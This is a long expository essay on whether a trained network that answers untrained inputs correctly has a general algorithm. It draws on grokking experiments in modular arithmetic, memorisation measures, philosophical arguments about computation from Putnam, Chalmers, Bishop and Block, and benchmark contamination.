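# Correct answers on untrained inputs as the test of a general algorithm

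## Functions, lookup tables, algorithms and trained networks

Correctness on untrained inputs is a proposed test of whether a trained system has a general algorithm or only a store of answers. The question arises mainly for neural networks, which are programs whose output depends on a large collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights gradually until the outputs on a set of examples match the right answers. A network that gets every example right may have stored the answers or may have a method for working them out. Both kinds of network answer the training examples correctly, so those examples can't be used to tell them apart. An input left out of training is more informative, because a network with a general method can work out the answer even though it was never stored.

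The best-studied case is a small network trained on clock arithmetic, where researchers can check every possible input and then take the network apart.

### Functions and procedures

A mathematical function specifies only which output goes with which input. In set theory, it is a set of ordered pairs in which no input occurs with two different outputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus*, an entry on a formal notation for functions, contrasts this view with one that treats functions as rules of computation. Two rules can agree on every input and still be different rules, and according to the entry, there is no general way to decide whether two such descriptions are equal. Here "function" has the set-theoretic sense, and "procedure" means a way of getting from the input to the output.

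Take addition modulo 113. The inputs are two whole numbers a and b between 0 and 112, and the output is the remainder of a + b after division by 113. It works like a clock with 113 hours: 70 + 60 is 130, which is 17 more than a full turn, so the output is 17. Many procedures compute this one function:

- Add the numbers, and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more.
- Start at a and count forward b steps, going back to 0 after 112.
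- Turn a pointer through a/113 of a circle, then through b/113 of a circle, and read off where it stops. For 70 and 60 the pointer turns about 223 degrees and then about 191, and stops 54 degrees past the top, at the mark for 17.
- Find row a and column b in a printed table of all the sums, and read the entry.

These four procedures compute the same function but differ in speed and in how much they store. Counting takes longer as b grows, and the printed table needs a cell for every pair.

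An algorithm is a finite list of definite steps that work for every input of the intended kind. These inputs form the *domain*, the set of inputs for which the function has a value and the procedure is claimed to be general. For addition modulo 113, the domain is all 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs of integers from 0 to 112.

### A partial table and a rule

A lookup table consists of one stored entry for each input it covers and a procedure for finding that entry. Programmers use lookup tables because fetching a stored value is often faster than computing it again. A table can cover the whole domain, like the printed one above, or only part of it.

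Suppose someone fills in a random 30% of the table of sums modulo 113. The table then has about 3,830 entries and is missing about 8,939. Three terms help describe what it gets right. The *target function* f defines the right answers, here the sums modulo 113. The *mechanism* M is the thing being examined, with its code or weights fixed. The *correctness set* contains every input x in the domain for which M(x) = f(x).

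If the partial table gives no output when an entry is missing, its correctness set is exactly its 3,830 entries. A programmer could add a fallback, such as "output 0 when there is no entry". Each number from 0 to 112 is the right answer for exactly 113 pairs, because for every a there is one b that produces it. The fallback is therefore right on about 79 of the missing pairs, or 0.9% of them, and a random guess does equally well on average. The pairs it gets right by luck are untrained but still belong to the table's correctness set, because the definition compares only outputs. The add-and-subtract rule has all 12,769 pairs in its correctness set without storing any sums.

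In machine learning, the *training set* contains the examples used to adjust the network's weights. Researchers keep back other examples, the *held-out* or *test set*, and use them only to measure accuracy, the share of answers that are right. Many projects also keep back a validation set for choosing settings such as the size of the network, but in the arithmetic experiments "validation" and "test" both refer to the pairs left out of training. An *untrained input* is any input in the domain that was not in the training set.

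A held-out set of photographs or English sentences is a tiny sample from a domain that nobody could list, but the domain of modular addition can be small enough to test completely. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses the modulus 113 and a 30% split, which gives about 3,830 pairs for training and leaves all the others, about 8,939, for testing. Running the network on every pair in the domain therefore gives its exact correctness set.

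### The grokking experiments

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on tables of this sort. Each table showed the results of an operation on two symbols, and the networks had to fill in the cells left blank. The networks were transformers, the design used in most language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols. Every number entered the network as a separate symbol, and nothing in the input indicated that 12 comes after 11, or that the symbols were numbers at all. The networks could learn such structure only from the filled cells.

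Power and colleagues' best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of the pairs in the training set. Accuracy on the trained pairs was nearly perfect after fewer than 1,000 steps (adjustments of the weights). Accuracy on the untrained pairs barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to reach the same level. They called this late improvement "grokking". Before this result, most practitioners would have stopped training a network that fit its training set perfectly but was no longer improving on held-out examples.

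The delay depended on how much of the table was used for training. Grokking was typical when the training set was close to the smallest that allowed the network to generalise; with larger sets, the two accuracies rose more or less together. In one task, on the permutations of five objects, removing one percentage point of the data when training on about 25–30% of the table lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks did not generalise within the training budget even when trained on 95% of the table. Power and colleagues concluded that these networks had in effect only memorised the training pairs.

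In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a single-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 input pairs for training and the rest for testing, and trained for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. Accuracy on the trained pairs soon reached 100%, while accuracy on the untrained pairs stayed low for around 10,000 epochs and then rose to nearly 100%. The same pattern appeared from all five random starting points they plotted, and with other architectures and other prime moduli.

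They then worked out what the trained network computes, which resembles the pointer procedure. The network turns each number into angles on a circle, at five different frequencies (speeds of rotation), and uses standard trigonometric identities to combine the angles for a and b into the angle for a + b. For each candidate answer c, it then adds up terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), one for each frequency w. Every term peaks where c equals a + b modulo 113, and elsewhere the terms largely cancel.

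The evidence for this account includes interventions as well as resemblance. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network's output, performance fell to chance, but when they removed everything else, the network's error fell. These results are hard to reconcile with a store of separate answers, which should be spread over all frequencies and should be little affected by the loss of five.

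Nanda and colleagues used the same intervention to date the change. For roughly the first 1,400 epochs, removing the five frequencies did no harm on the trained pairs, so the network was answering those pairs by some other means. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the removal did more and more damage, although the error on untrained pairs hardly changed. That error fell sharply only after epoch 9,400, up to about epoch 14,000, as the rest of the memorised solution disappeared. They attribute the disappearance to *weight decay*, a setting that pulls all weights towards zero during training and so favours solutions that need smaller weights. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure. This does not hold for every network, since the one in Power and colleagues' division run grokked without weight decay.

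### What later work confirmed and corrected

The delayed change is easy to reproduce, and researchers now have working definitions for it. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) counts a run as grokking when test accuracy first passes 95% at least 500 epochs after training accuracy reaches 100%. Researchers have also found the rotation mechanism in a very different setting. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) represents the numbers as pictures and reports both grokking and the trigonometric identities in a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images.

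Researchers now know more than they did in 2023 about how the parts of a network combine. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer, in which each unit carries a single frequency. One unit gives a noisy signal about the sum. Adding up many units with different frequencies and starting angles cancels most of the noise, much as a majority vote can be right when individual voters are unreliable. He, Wang and colleagues prove that in an idealised network whose units are perfectly balanced, the total has its highest peak at a + b. False peaks half as high remain at 2a and 2b, but they do no harm once the weights are large enough.

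Researchers have disagreed more about whether all such networks use the same algorithm. Earlier work had distinguished a "Clock" procedure from a "Pizza" procedure. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one abstract algorithm, just as two programs can carry out the same graph search with different data structures. They model this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, in which a number's remainders together identify it: among the numbers from 0 to 90, only 10 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, groups of units each narrow the answer to a set of candidates, and the sets overlap at the right one. A prime modulus such as 113 does not split into smaller factors, so the sets are approximate. *On the geometry and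 topology of representations* (2025) similarly hypothesizes that the different architectures reach the same geometric map by different intermediate steps. On either view, the number of algorithms depends on how much detail is used to describe them, which does not affect the networks' accuracy on untrained pairs.

He and colleagues also found that a network can answer an untrained pair correctly because it has memorised the same two numbers in the opposite order. They trained a network on addition modulo 23, with three quarters of the pairs in the training set. At the end of the memorising stage, it was right on the trained pairs and on held-out pairs whose reverse was in the training set, such as (5, 9) when (9, 5) was trained. It failed completely on the other held-out pairs. The network first adds the codes for the two numbers, so it must give the same output in either order. With a split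 of that size, roughly seven in ten held-out pairs have a trained reverse, so a network of this design can be right on most of its test set using only stored sums and this built-in symmetry.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) most directly challenges the usual account of when a network learns a general algorithm. Swaroop trained networks with one hidden layer on 30% of the sums modulo 97 and saved each network when it first got 99% of the trained pairs right. At that point, accuracy on the untrained pairs averaged 0.00% over 15 runs, worse than the 1% expected from guessing. Swaroop then measured the main frequency and starting angles of each hidden unit and built a new network, replacing the actual weights with clean waves that had those values. The rebuilt network was right on 85% of the untrained pairs. The original networks reached 99.98% when trained to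 the end.

Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that was already there. The experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, because the rebuilt network is a different mechanism and its clean waves came from an experimenter who knew what a solution looks like. But the same reconstruction applied to random weights gave only about 1%, so the trained weights did supply the frequencies and angles that made it work. The result covers one task and one simple architecture, and the reconstruction failed when the hidden units used the tanh function, one of five types tried. Swaroop also corrects a detail of the earlier picture, finding that the input weights in these networks follow square waves, which jump between two levels, rather than the smooth waves found in transformers.

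One network can hold both stored answers and a general rule. *To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) showed this with networks that memorised deliberately wrong sums while getting untrained ones right. A jump in accuracy on untrained pairs therefore does not necessarily mean that one kind of mechanism has just replaced the other. In the transformers of Nanda and colleagues, the rotation was already contributing to the answers on trained pairs thousands of epochs before the jump. In Swaroop's networks, much of what the rotation requires was in the weights while the networks still got fewer than one in ten thousand untrained pairs right. The jump could mark the arrival of an algorithm, or only the point at which one that was already present starts to decide the output.

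## The criterion and three meanings of "counterfactual"

The proposed criterion compares a mechanism with its target function on the inputs that training left out. Let D be the domain, T the training set and U the set of untrained inputs. The criterion is then:

M has a general algorithm for f on D if and only if M(x) = f(x) for every x in U.

The mechanism has a general algorithm if it would give the right answer to every input in the domain that was not in its training set. Equivalently, every member of U must also belong to the correctness set C.

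Informal versions often leave out the word "every", so it is unclear how many untrained inputs the mechanism has to get right:

- **Some.** M is right on at least one untrained input. The partial table that outputs 0 for a missing entry passes on its lucky hits alone.
- **Most.** M is right on more than a chosen share of U. The share it gets right, |U ∩ C| / |U|, is its *coverage*. The table with the fallback has a coverage of 0.9%, so any serious threshold excludes it, but someone has to choose the threshold.
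- **All.** Coverage is 100%, and a single error means failure. An accuracy of 99.98%, which Swaroop's fully trained networks reached, means about one error among some 6,590 untrained pairs. A network with that score fails.

Here "the criterion" means the version with "all".

The criterion doesn't require correct answers on the trained inputs, so the networks of Doshi and colleagues, which memorised deliberately wrong sums, could pass it while being wrong on part of the domain. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of memorisation in large language models, suggest a definition that doesn't mention training. They distinguish an algorithm that a model can describe as a series of steps from one that it carries out itself. A model has an algorithm in the second sense, "in its behavior", if it is correct on all the algorithm's inputs, or on a selected sample when there are too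 many to try. This definition amounts to C = D, so a network that memorised wrong sums fails it.

However, a system that stored every correct answer would pass the test. Hartmann and colleagues separately ask whether a model has learned the underlying algorithm or only memorised many examples, a question they consider important for auditing. For a language model, M must also include the rule that turns the model's probabilities into text, because different rules can produce different answers from the same weights.

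Under a related definition, a black box really calculates f if it contains a finite program that returns f(x) for every possible input x. If the domain is infinite, such as the whole numbers, this rules out a pure lookup table, which would need infinitely many entries. Addition modulo 113 has only 12,769 input pairs, so a complete lookup table for it is finite and meets the definition.

All these definitions depend on what a mechanism *would* do. M(x) is the output that M would give if someone entered x, and it has a definite value even if nobody ever does. Philosophers had already debated such conditionals for a reason unrelated to training.

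### Putnam's rock

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* begins with the difficulty of finding a principle behind the everyday distinction between calculators, which compute, and rocks, which don't. A simple proposal is that a physical system carries out a computation when its successive states match those of the computation. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that such a match always exists. *What is a physical realization* (Giunti 2017) quotes his claim that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton". An open system is one that its surroundings can affect. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state.

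Putnam's argument starts with automata that take no input, and it runs as follows:

1. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. In seven one-minute steps the automaton goes through ABABABA.
2. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because changing radiation and gravity from outside always reach it. Its states in the seven minutes therefore form seven groups, s1 to s7, with no overlap.
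3. Define a new state, a, as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7", and another, b, as "s2 or s4 or s6".
4. Match a with A and b with B. The rock has now gone through abababa, as the automaton requires.

The same method works for any automaton without input and any system that never repeats a state. Putnam used it to argue against computational functionalism, the view that to have a mind is to implement the right automaton. If a rock implements every automaton, then this view implies that the rock has a mind.

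The recipe resembles a partial lookup table. Putnam builds the match after the run, with one entry for each minute and no entries for states the rock did not pass through.

### Transitions that never occur

In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) replied that the rock satisfies the wrong kind of conditional. Others had complained that "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" is not a natural state. Chalmers sets this complaint aside because there seems to be no objective line between natural and unnatural states. His own objection is about what "if the system is in a, it goes into b" means. On a weak reading, it means only that b followed each time the rock was in a. Implementation requires the *strong conditional* that if the system were in a, however it got there, it would go into b.

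The rock fails this requirement even for the transitions that did occur. A slightly different gust or ray of light after 12:01 could have put it into a state that belongs to neither a nor b. Putnam tried to show that each state determines the next, but his proof also uses information about the rock's surroundings during the next minute. Chalmers objects that the state in one minute has to lead to the next without that information.

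Putnam's recipe also fails for transitions that never occurred. Suppose the automaton's rule also includes C → D and D → E, although a run that starts in A never reaches C. An implementation needs a physical state that matches C and would lead to one that matches D, but the recipe assigns no physical state to C. The rule for C still holds on the weak reading, but only because the rock was never in C. The recipe therefore reproduces only a *trace*, the sequence of states on one run.

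Putnam had answered a similar complaint in his book by arguing that counterfactuals depend on a vague notion of similarity between possible worlds. Chalmers replies that his conditionals need no such notion. They require the system to make the transition in all, or perhaps most, situations in which it is in the first state, much as the law of gravity applies whenever two bodies have mass.

Chalmers shows that a rock with a clock and a dial can satisfy even strong conditionals for automata without input. He then turns to automata with inputs and structured states. In 2017, Giunti wrote that neither philosophers nor AI researchers yet shared a definition of physical realization.

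An untrained input is like the state C in that no step of training shows what the mechanism does there. The criterion also requires the conditional to hold in such cases, but only for inputs and outputs, whereas Chalmers's conditionals also cover the transitions between internal states. A network can therefore meet the criterion without implementing the algorithm a researcher has in mind.

### Bishop's rejoinder

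Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that transitions that never occur can't affect conscious experience. Suppose a robot, R1, has experiences because of the program it runs, and it spends some time reporting the colour of a red square. Bishop deletes the branches that the program doesn't take during that time, one after another, until only a fixed sequence of states remains. The resulting robot, R2, can only run through that sequence, and Putnam's recipe lets us map the sequence onto any open system.

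If R1 experiences red and R2 doesn't, the experience must change at one of the deletions. But each deletion removes only code that the robot never runs, and Bishop finds it implausible that such code could affect what the robot feels. He concludes that if R1 has experiences because of its program, any open system has experiences too, and he takes this as a reason to reject functionalism.

Chalmers objected that R1 is sensitive to its input while R2 is not. In reply, Bishop imagines that the link to R1's camera breaks, so that its image memory always contains a red square. R1 is now insensitive to what is in front of it, but its program reads the same data as before, so its experience should be unchanged. This reply is less convincing than the deletions, because R1's program still has its branches, and R1 would report green if something put a green square into the memory.

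Chalmers had made a similar point in 1996 about people who can't see, hear or move, whose brains would still respond if something stimulated the visual cortex. That point doesn't address the deletions. Chalmers knew of a related argument by Tim Maudlin from 1989, about blocking a connection in an idle part of a system, and thought it needed separate treatment.

Bishop's argument is about conscious experience, and it relies on the intuition that what a robot feels now depends only on what is happening in it now. Whether a program is a general algorithm depends on what it does across a whole range of inputs, so code that does nothing in one run can still matter. For example, the rule "add the numbers, and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more" gives 50 for 20 and 30 without using the subtraction. Deleting the subtraction leaves the steps of that run unchanged, but the program then gives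 130 for 70 and 60 instead of 17. Its correctness set shrinks from 12,769 pairs to the 6,441 whose ordinary sum is below 113, so it now works for only about half the domain and is no longer a general algorithm.

Part of Bishop's argument still applies. The full and the shortened program both get 50 by adding, so the deleted step is irrelevant to how either got this answer. A complete record of one run may therefore settle whether and how a mechanism computed its answer, but it can't establish that the mechanism has a general algorithm.

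### Three things to vary

In work on neural networks, "counterfactual" may refer to a change in the input, in the training set or in the network's internal states. Each change goes with a different question about a mechanism M and an input x:

- **The input question.** What would M output if someone gave it x? The weights stay as they are.
- **The training question.** What would a model trained without x output on x? The input is the same, but the training set differs, and so do the resulting weights.
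- **The internal-state question.** What would M output on x if one of its internal states had a different value? The weights and the input are the same, and an experimenter overwrites a state during the calculation, for example with its value on another input (an interchange intervention).

The criterion consists of answers to the input question. On a trained pair such as (70, 60), a store and a rule both give 17. The training question can tell them apart, because a rule should still give 17 if that pair is left out of training, while a store should not. Hartmann and colleagues suggest the same test for facts. If a model trained without any statement of a fact still gives that fact, it must have worked it out from others.

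Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, turn the training question into a number. Feldman's earlier *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) had introduced the idea. Let y be the answer that the training set gives for x, and let h be a network that comes out of training. The *memorisation score* of x is:

mem(x) = Pr[h(x) = y, after training on T] − Pr[h(x) = y, after training on T without x]

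The probabilities cover the random parts of training, such as the starting weights. A score near 1 means that networks give this answer only if they trained on the example. Deliberately wrong sums should score close to 1, since nothing else in the table would lead a network to give them. A score near 0 means that training on the example made little difference to the network's answer for it.

Computing this directly requires many new training runs for every example. Feldman and Zhang estimated that 50,000 examples would take millions of runs to get a standard deviation below 0.1. They instead trained each network on a random 70% of the examples, then compared the networks trained with and without each example. They used 2,000 networks for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. About 32% of its training examples scored 0.3 or more.

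Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, extended the measure to text. With A for the training method, S for a random part of the data and q for the share of next words (or pieces of words) that a model predicts correctly, their definition is:

mem(x) = E[q(A(S), x), given that x is in S] − E[q(A(S), x), given that x is not in S]

E is the average over random choices of S and over the randomness of training. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of the documents. Unusual texts, such as passages in capital letters or in several languages, scored highest, up to about 0.65 among their published examples. Stock-market notices written from a template scored about 0.04, because removing one leaves many near-copies in the training set.

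A low score is therefore weak evidence of a general rule. The memorising network from He and colleagues could answer (5, 9) from a stored (9, 5), so (5, 9) would score about zero even if the network had no general rule.

The definition is still in use. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates it, and *TRAP* (2026) estimates the quantity it defines with only two models, each trained on one half of the data. According to *TRAP*, one such pair gives an unbiased but noisy estimate.

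Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, point out that averages of this kind describe an architecture rather than any one model. They define memorisation for a single training run as the model's performance on x minus the performance it would have had without training on x. Nobody can observe the second quantity in that run, so they estimate memorisation for whole batches of examples. They compare the change in performance on a batch after training on it with the change on held-out text over the same period, assuming that both would have changed equally without the training. This method estimates one model's average memorisation of a batch, but can't estimate its memorisation of a single example.

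### A network trained on every pair

Suppose that the training set contains all 12,769 pairs of addition modulo 113, and that the network gets every one right. U is then empty, and the three readings of the criterion give different results. "All" is vacuously true, like the weak conditional about a state that the rock never entered, because there is no untrained pair on which the network could fail. "Some" is false because there is no untrained pair for the network to get right, and "most" is undefined because coverage would be 0 divided by 0.

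He et al. ran most of their experiments without a test set, training on all 529 sums modulo 23. Each of the 512 hidden units still settled on a single frequency, and together they covered all 11 available frequencies. But a network can also answer every input correctly by storing the answers. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) describes a network with one hidden layer of 2p² units (25,538 for a modulus of 113) that can store any table of this form entry by entry. If training on every pair produced those weights, the network would satisfy the criterion just as the rotating one does.

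We can still answer the training question by leaving out (70, 60), training new networks on the remaining 12,768 pairs, and checking whether they output 17. If the network's design makes the order of the numbers irrelevant, we must also leave out (60, 70), because otherwise the stored sum for that pair will supply the answer. A training method that only fills in a table should get the missing pair right about once in 113 attempts, so the memorisation score would be about 0.99.

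The score should be close to zero for the transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained, since those models learned nearly all the sums from 30% of the table. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) gives a reason to expect the same from larger training sets. Memorising becomes less efficient as the number of examples grows, because the network needs larger weights to give equally confident answers. Beyond a critical training-set size, weight decay favours the general solution. Together these results make a high score unlikely, although neither comes from training with just one pair left out.

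Even an exact score would describe the training method as much as the network being studied. If a method produces a rotating network in nine runs out of ten and a pure store in the tenth, the score for (70, 60) is about 0.1, whichever of the ten networks a researcher is studying. Repeating one run from the same starting weights, with only that pair left out, gives a closer comparison but still tests a second network.

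A hand-written program such as the add-and-subtract rule was never trained, so there is no version trained without (70, 60) to compare it with. But the input question has an answer for all 12,769 pairs, because all of them are untrained.

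## Whether coverage is sufficient or necessary for having an algorithm

The criterion combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that full coverage is *sufficient*, so any mechanism that is right on every untrained input has a general algorithm. The second is that full coverage is *necessary*, so a mechanism that is wrong on even one untrained input does not have a general algorithm.

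The argument for sufficiency is short:

1. If an input was not in the training set, training did not store its answer.
2. If training did not store the answer, the mechanism must compute it.
3. A mechanism that is right on every untrained input therefore computes all those answers, so it has a general algorithm.

This fits the transformers of Nanda and colleagues well. Their weights started out random, training supplied the answers to 30% of the sums, and the remaining answers had no other possible source. But both premises are about where correct answers can come from, and some mechanisms can get them from other sources.

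### A table written by its makers

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that gives the right answers without having learned them or worked them out. He was criticizing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He first strengthened the idea behind the test, so that a system counts as intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including those no judge ever makes. Like the criterion, this definition covers every possible input and ignores what happens inside the system.

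To build Block's machine, a large team of programmers lists every possible hour-long conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The list is finite because a person can type only so much in an hour. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine randomly picks a listed conversation that begins with A and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B, C and prints the next sentence. It always replies sensibly, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

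The machine has no training set, so every conversation is an untrained input and its coverage is 100%. A programmer could build a simpler version by typing all 12,769 sums modulo 113 into a table. Training stored none of these answers, so they all count as correct answers on untrained inputs, but the machine looks them up instead of adding. The second premise is therefore false as it stands.

One could defend the test by saying that somebody did compute the answers in the list Block's machine uses, only earlier and elsewhere. Block's own comparison suggests this. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other, so the brilliance of his play belongs to them. But Block adds that his machine would be just as unintelligent if its list had come about by a cosmic accident. The objection to the machine is therefore that it does so little with an input, regardless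 of how the list was made.

One objection Block answers is that the list would be impossibly long, since an hour's conversation allows something like 10^1500 strings of sentences. He replies that a machine only has to be conceivable to refute a claim about what intelligence is. He wouldn't need that reply for modular addition, because the complete table fits into about 13 kilobytes of memory.

Another objection is that the programmers must know in advance how long the test will last. Block points out that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test lasting five hundred years. The objection is stronger in arithmetic, because a lookup table can't cover an infinite domain, while the method taught in schools can add whole numbers of any length. The typed-in table is therefore a counterexample only on finite domains.

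Defenders of the Turing test could also add a condition, such as forbidding a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block responds that this concedes his point, because the condition concerns how the machine produces its replies. Similarly, changing the coverage criterion to "full coverage, with far fewer entries than inputs" would exclude the table of sums, but coverage alone would no longer be sufficient.

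*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, matters for judging that it lacks intelligence. Whether or not this is right about conversation, it doesn't apply to the sums, because the table and the add-and-subtract rule give the same output for every pair and so can't be told apart by their answers.

A defender of sufficiency might instead accept the table as an algorithm, in which case it is no counterexample. "Find row a and column b, and read the entry" is a finite list of definite steps that works for every pair. But the criterion was meant to distinguish a store of answers from a method for working them out, and it can't do that if looking up a stored answer counts as such a method.

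### Two entries that answer every integer

A mechanism that stores a few examples and copies answers from them can still be correct across an infinite domain. Suppose the target function is "Is x greater than 50?" for all integers. A program stores two examples, 50 (no) and 51 (yes). Given any other integer, it finds the nearer of the two and copies its answer. Every integer below 50 is nearer to 50, and every integer above 51 is nearer to 51, so the program is right on every integer.

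The natural reply is that the entries now act as *parameters*, the adjustable numbers in a rule. If the stored examples are p (no) and q (yes), with p smaller than q, copying the nearer one's answer amounts to testing whether x is greater than (p + q)/2. With 50 and 51, the boundary is at 50.5. 0 and 101 would work equally well because they have the same midpoint. With 0 and 61, the boundary would be at 30.5, and the program would be wrong on every integer from 31 to 50.

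This reply seems correct. A programmer who writes "x > 50" also stores a number, and nobody would say that the resulting program looks up its answers. Changing an entry shows the difference from an ordinary table. If 61 replaces 51, the boundary moves to 55.5 and the answers for 51 to 55 change, whereas changing one entry in the complete table of sums changes only one answer.

But if two remembered examples and a way of comparing them make up an algorithm, a mechanism can store its training examples word for word and still compute its other answers. Full coverage would then not show that the mechanism has stopped relying on stored examples.

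The program also relies heavily on its measure of distance, which the programmer supplied. Copying the nearest entry succeeds because the answer changes only once along the number line. In a partly filled table of sums modulo 113, copying from a neighbouring cell in the same row or column would always give a wrong answer, because the two cells never contain the same sum. For example, the cell for (70, 61) contains 18, but the right answer for (70, 60) is 17.

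A trained network can learn a better measure of distance. In *DNN or k-NN*, Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018) compared image-classifying networks with a lookup. They described each image by the values it produced just before the network's last layer, then classified a new image from the 30 training images with the most similar values. For the deepest networks, the lookup and the network gave the same label to almost every test image by the end of training. This agreement held only for networks that generalised well, and they concluded that memorising and generalising are compatible.

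Their result shows that a search through stored examples can have almost the same correctness set as a network, if the network's own layers supply the distances. It doesn't show that the network itself searches through its training images, because two standard classifiers that don't use neighbours also agreed with the network very closely.

### Copies of the test in the training data

The first premise, that training stores no answer for an input outside the training set, depends on which inputs count as the same. The memorising network of He and colleagues could answer (5, 9) because it had stored (9, 5). The problem is much larger with language models, because the training text may contain a test question worded differently.

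In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such questions in the public training data of the language model Olmo 3. They call a training item a *semantic duplicate* of a test item if learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. For example, one test item is to write a program that flattens a nested list, so that [1, [2, 3]] becomes [1, 2, 3]. The training data include a program for the same task with different variable names and a different method.

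They searched all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the much larger collection used at the start. A program first picked out the training items most similar to each test item, and a language model then checked whether they were duplicates. Every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site.

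Spiesberger and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds because they checked only the closest matches and the judge missed some duplicates. The judge also wrongly accepted as duplicates up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates in a sample they labelled by hand. With hundreds of candidates for each problem, this could produce many false matches, so they had a second model recheck them. The filters that developers normally use look mainly for shared strings of characters, and together they removed only 11% of the duplicates for CodeForces and 0.6% of those for MBPP.

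They also tested whether duplicates raise scores. They split a benchmark (a standard set of test items) in half, trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. On MBPP, semantic duplicates added 2 points on the half they duplicated and 7 on the other. Even when only 4 in every 10,000 training items were duplicates, their estimate of the natural rate, accuracy on held-out MuSR items rose by 10 to 11 points. Training on similar items that were not duplicates produced no such gain.

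The duplicates contradict the first premise, because the training set lacks the exact test item but contains a solution to it. Duplicates can't explain the gains on the other half of each benchmark, since the added training items didn't duplicate those questions. The model seems to have learned something that helps with new items from the same benchmark but mostly not with items from related benchmarks. Spiesberger and colleagues call this "shallow generalization". Their evidence that the gains don't extend to related benchmarks is weaker than the rest. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the benchmark they compared with MuSR, so it may have failed to improve there simply because the questions were too hard.

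Copies affect the evidence for coverage more than coverage itself. A model would need a copy for every untrained input to get full coverage from copies alone, which would make it another version of Block's table. But nobody can measure a language model's full coverage. Evaluators have only its score on a limited set of test items, and a modest number of copies can raise that score.

Excluding every input whose answer follows from a trained example would not fix the premise. A mechanism's general rule may itself come from its training examples, so all its answers follow from them in some sense. The exclusion needs a threshold for how easily an answer must follow from a trained example before the input is excluded, and the criterion doesn't provide one.

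### Two procedures behind the same sums

Even when a network's full coverage comes from an algorithm, the coverage doesn't show which one. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition modulo 59 and found two procedures that both use circles. One, which they call the Clock, is the rotation that Nanda and colleagues had found. The other, the Pizza, appeared when Zhong and colleagues held constant the network's *attention*, the part of a transformer that controls how much each input symbol contributes.

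An ordinary clock face, where hours add modulo 12, is enough to show how the two procedures differ. Both place each number on the circle, with 1 at 30 degrees and 3 at 90 degrees. The number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w is the angle between successive numbers.

The Clock then adds the two angles. For 1 and 3, the sum is 120 degrees, the position of 4. This addition requires multiplying the coordinates of the two points. One coordinate of the new point is cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb, and a similar identity gives the other. Each possible answer c then gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)).

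The Pizza doesn't need to multiply the two inputs:

1. Average the two points. For 1 and 3, the midpoint lies inside the circle in the direction of 60 degrees.
2. Find the line through the centre that the midpoint lies on. All pairs with the same sum share a line. The midpoints for 2 and 2 and for 12 and 4 also lie at 60 degrees. For 7 and 9, which make 4 on a clock, the midpoint is at 240 degrees, on the same line but on the other side of the centre.
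3. Double the angle. Twice 60 is 120, and twice 240 is 480, which is also 120 after a full turn. The network gets the effect of doubling from absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.
4. Give each c the score |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)), and choose the highest.

The lines divide the disc into slices, which explains the name. The extra factor in the Pizza's score is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The pair (1, 7) adds up to 8 and the pair (2, 8) to 10, but both have their midpoint at the centre, so a single Pizza gives both pairs the same scores.

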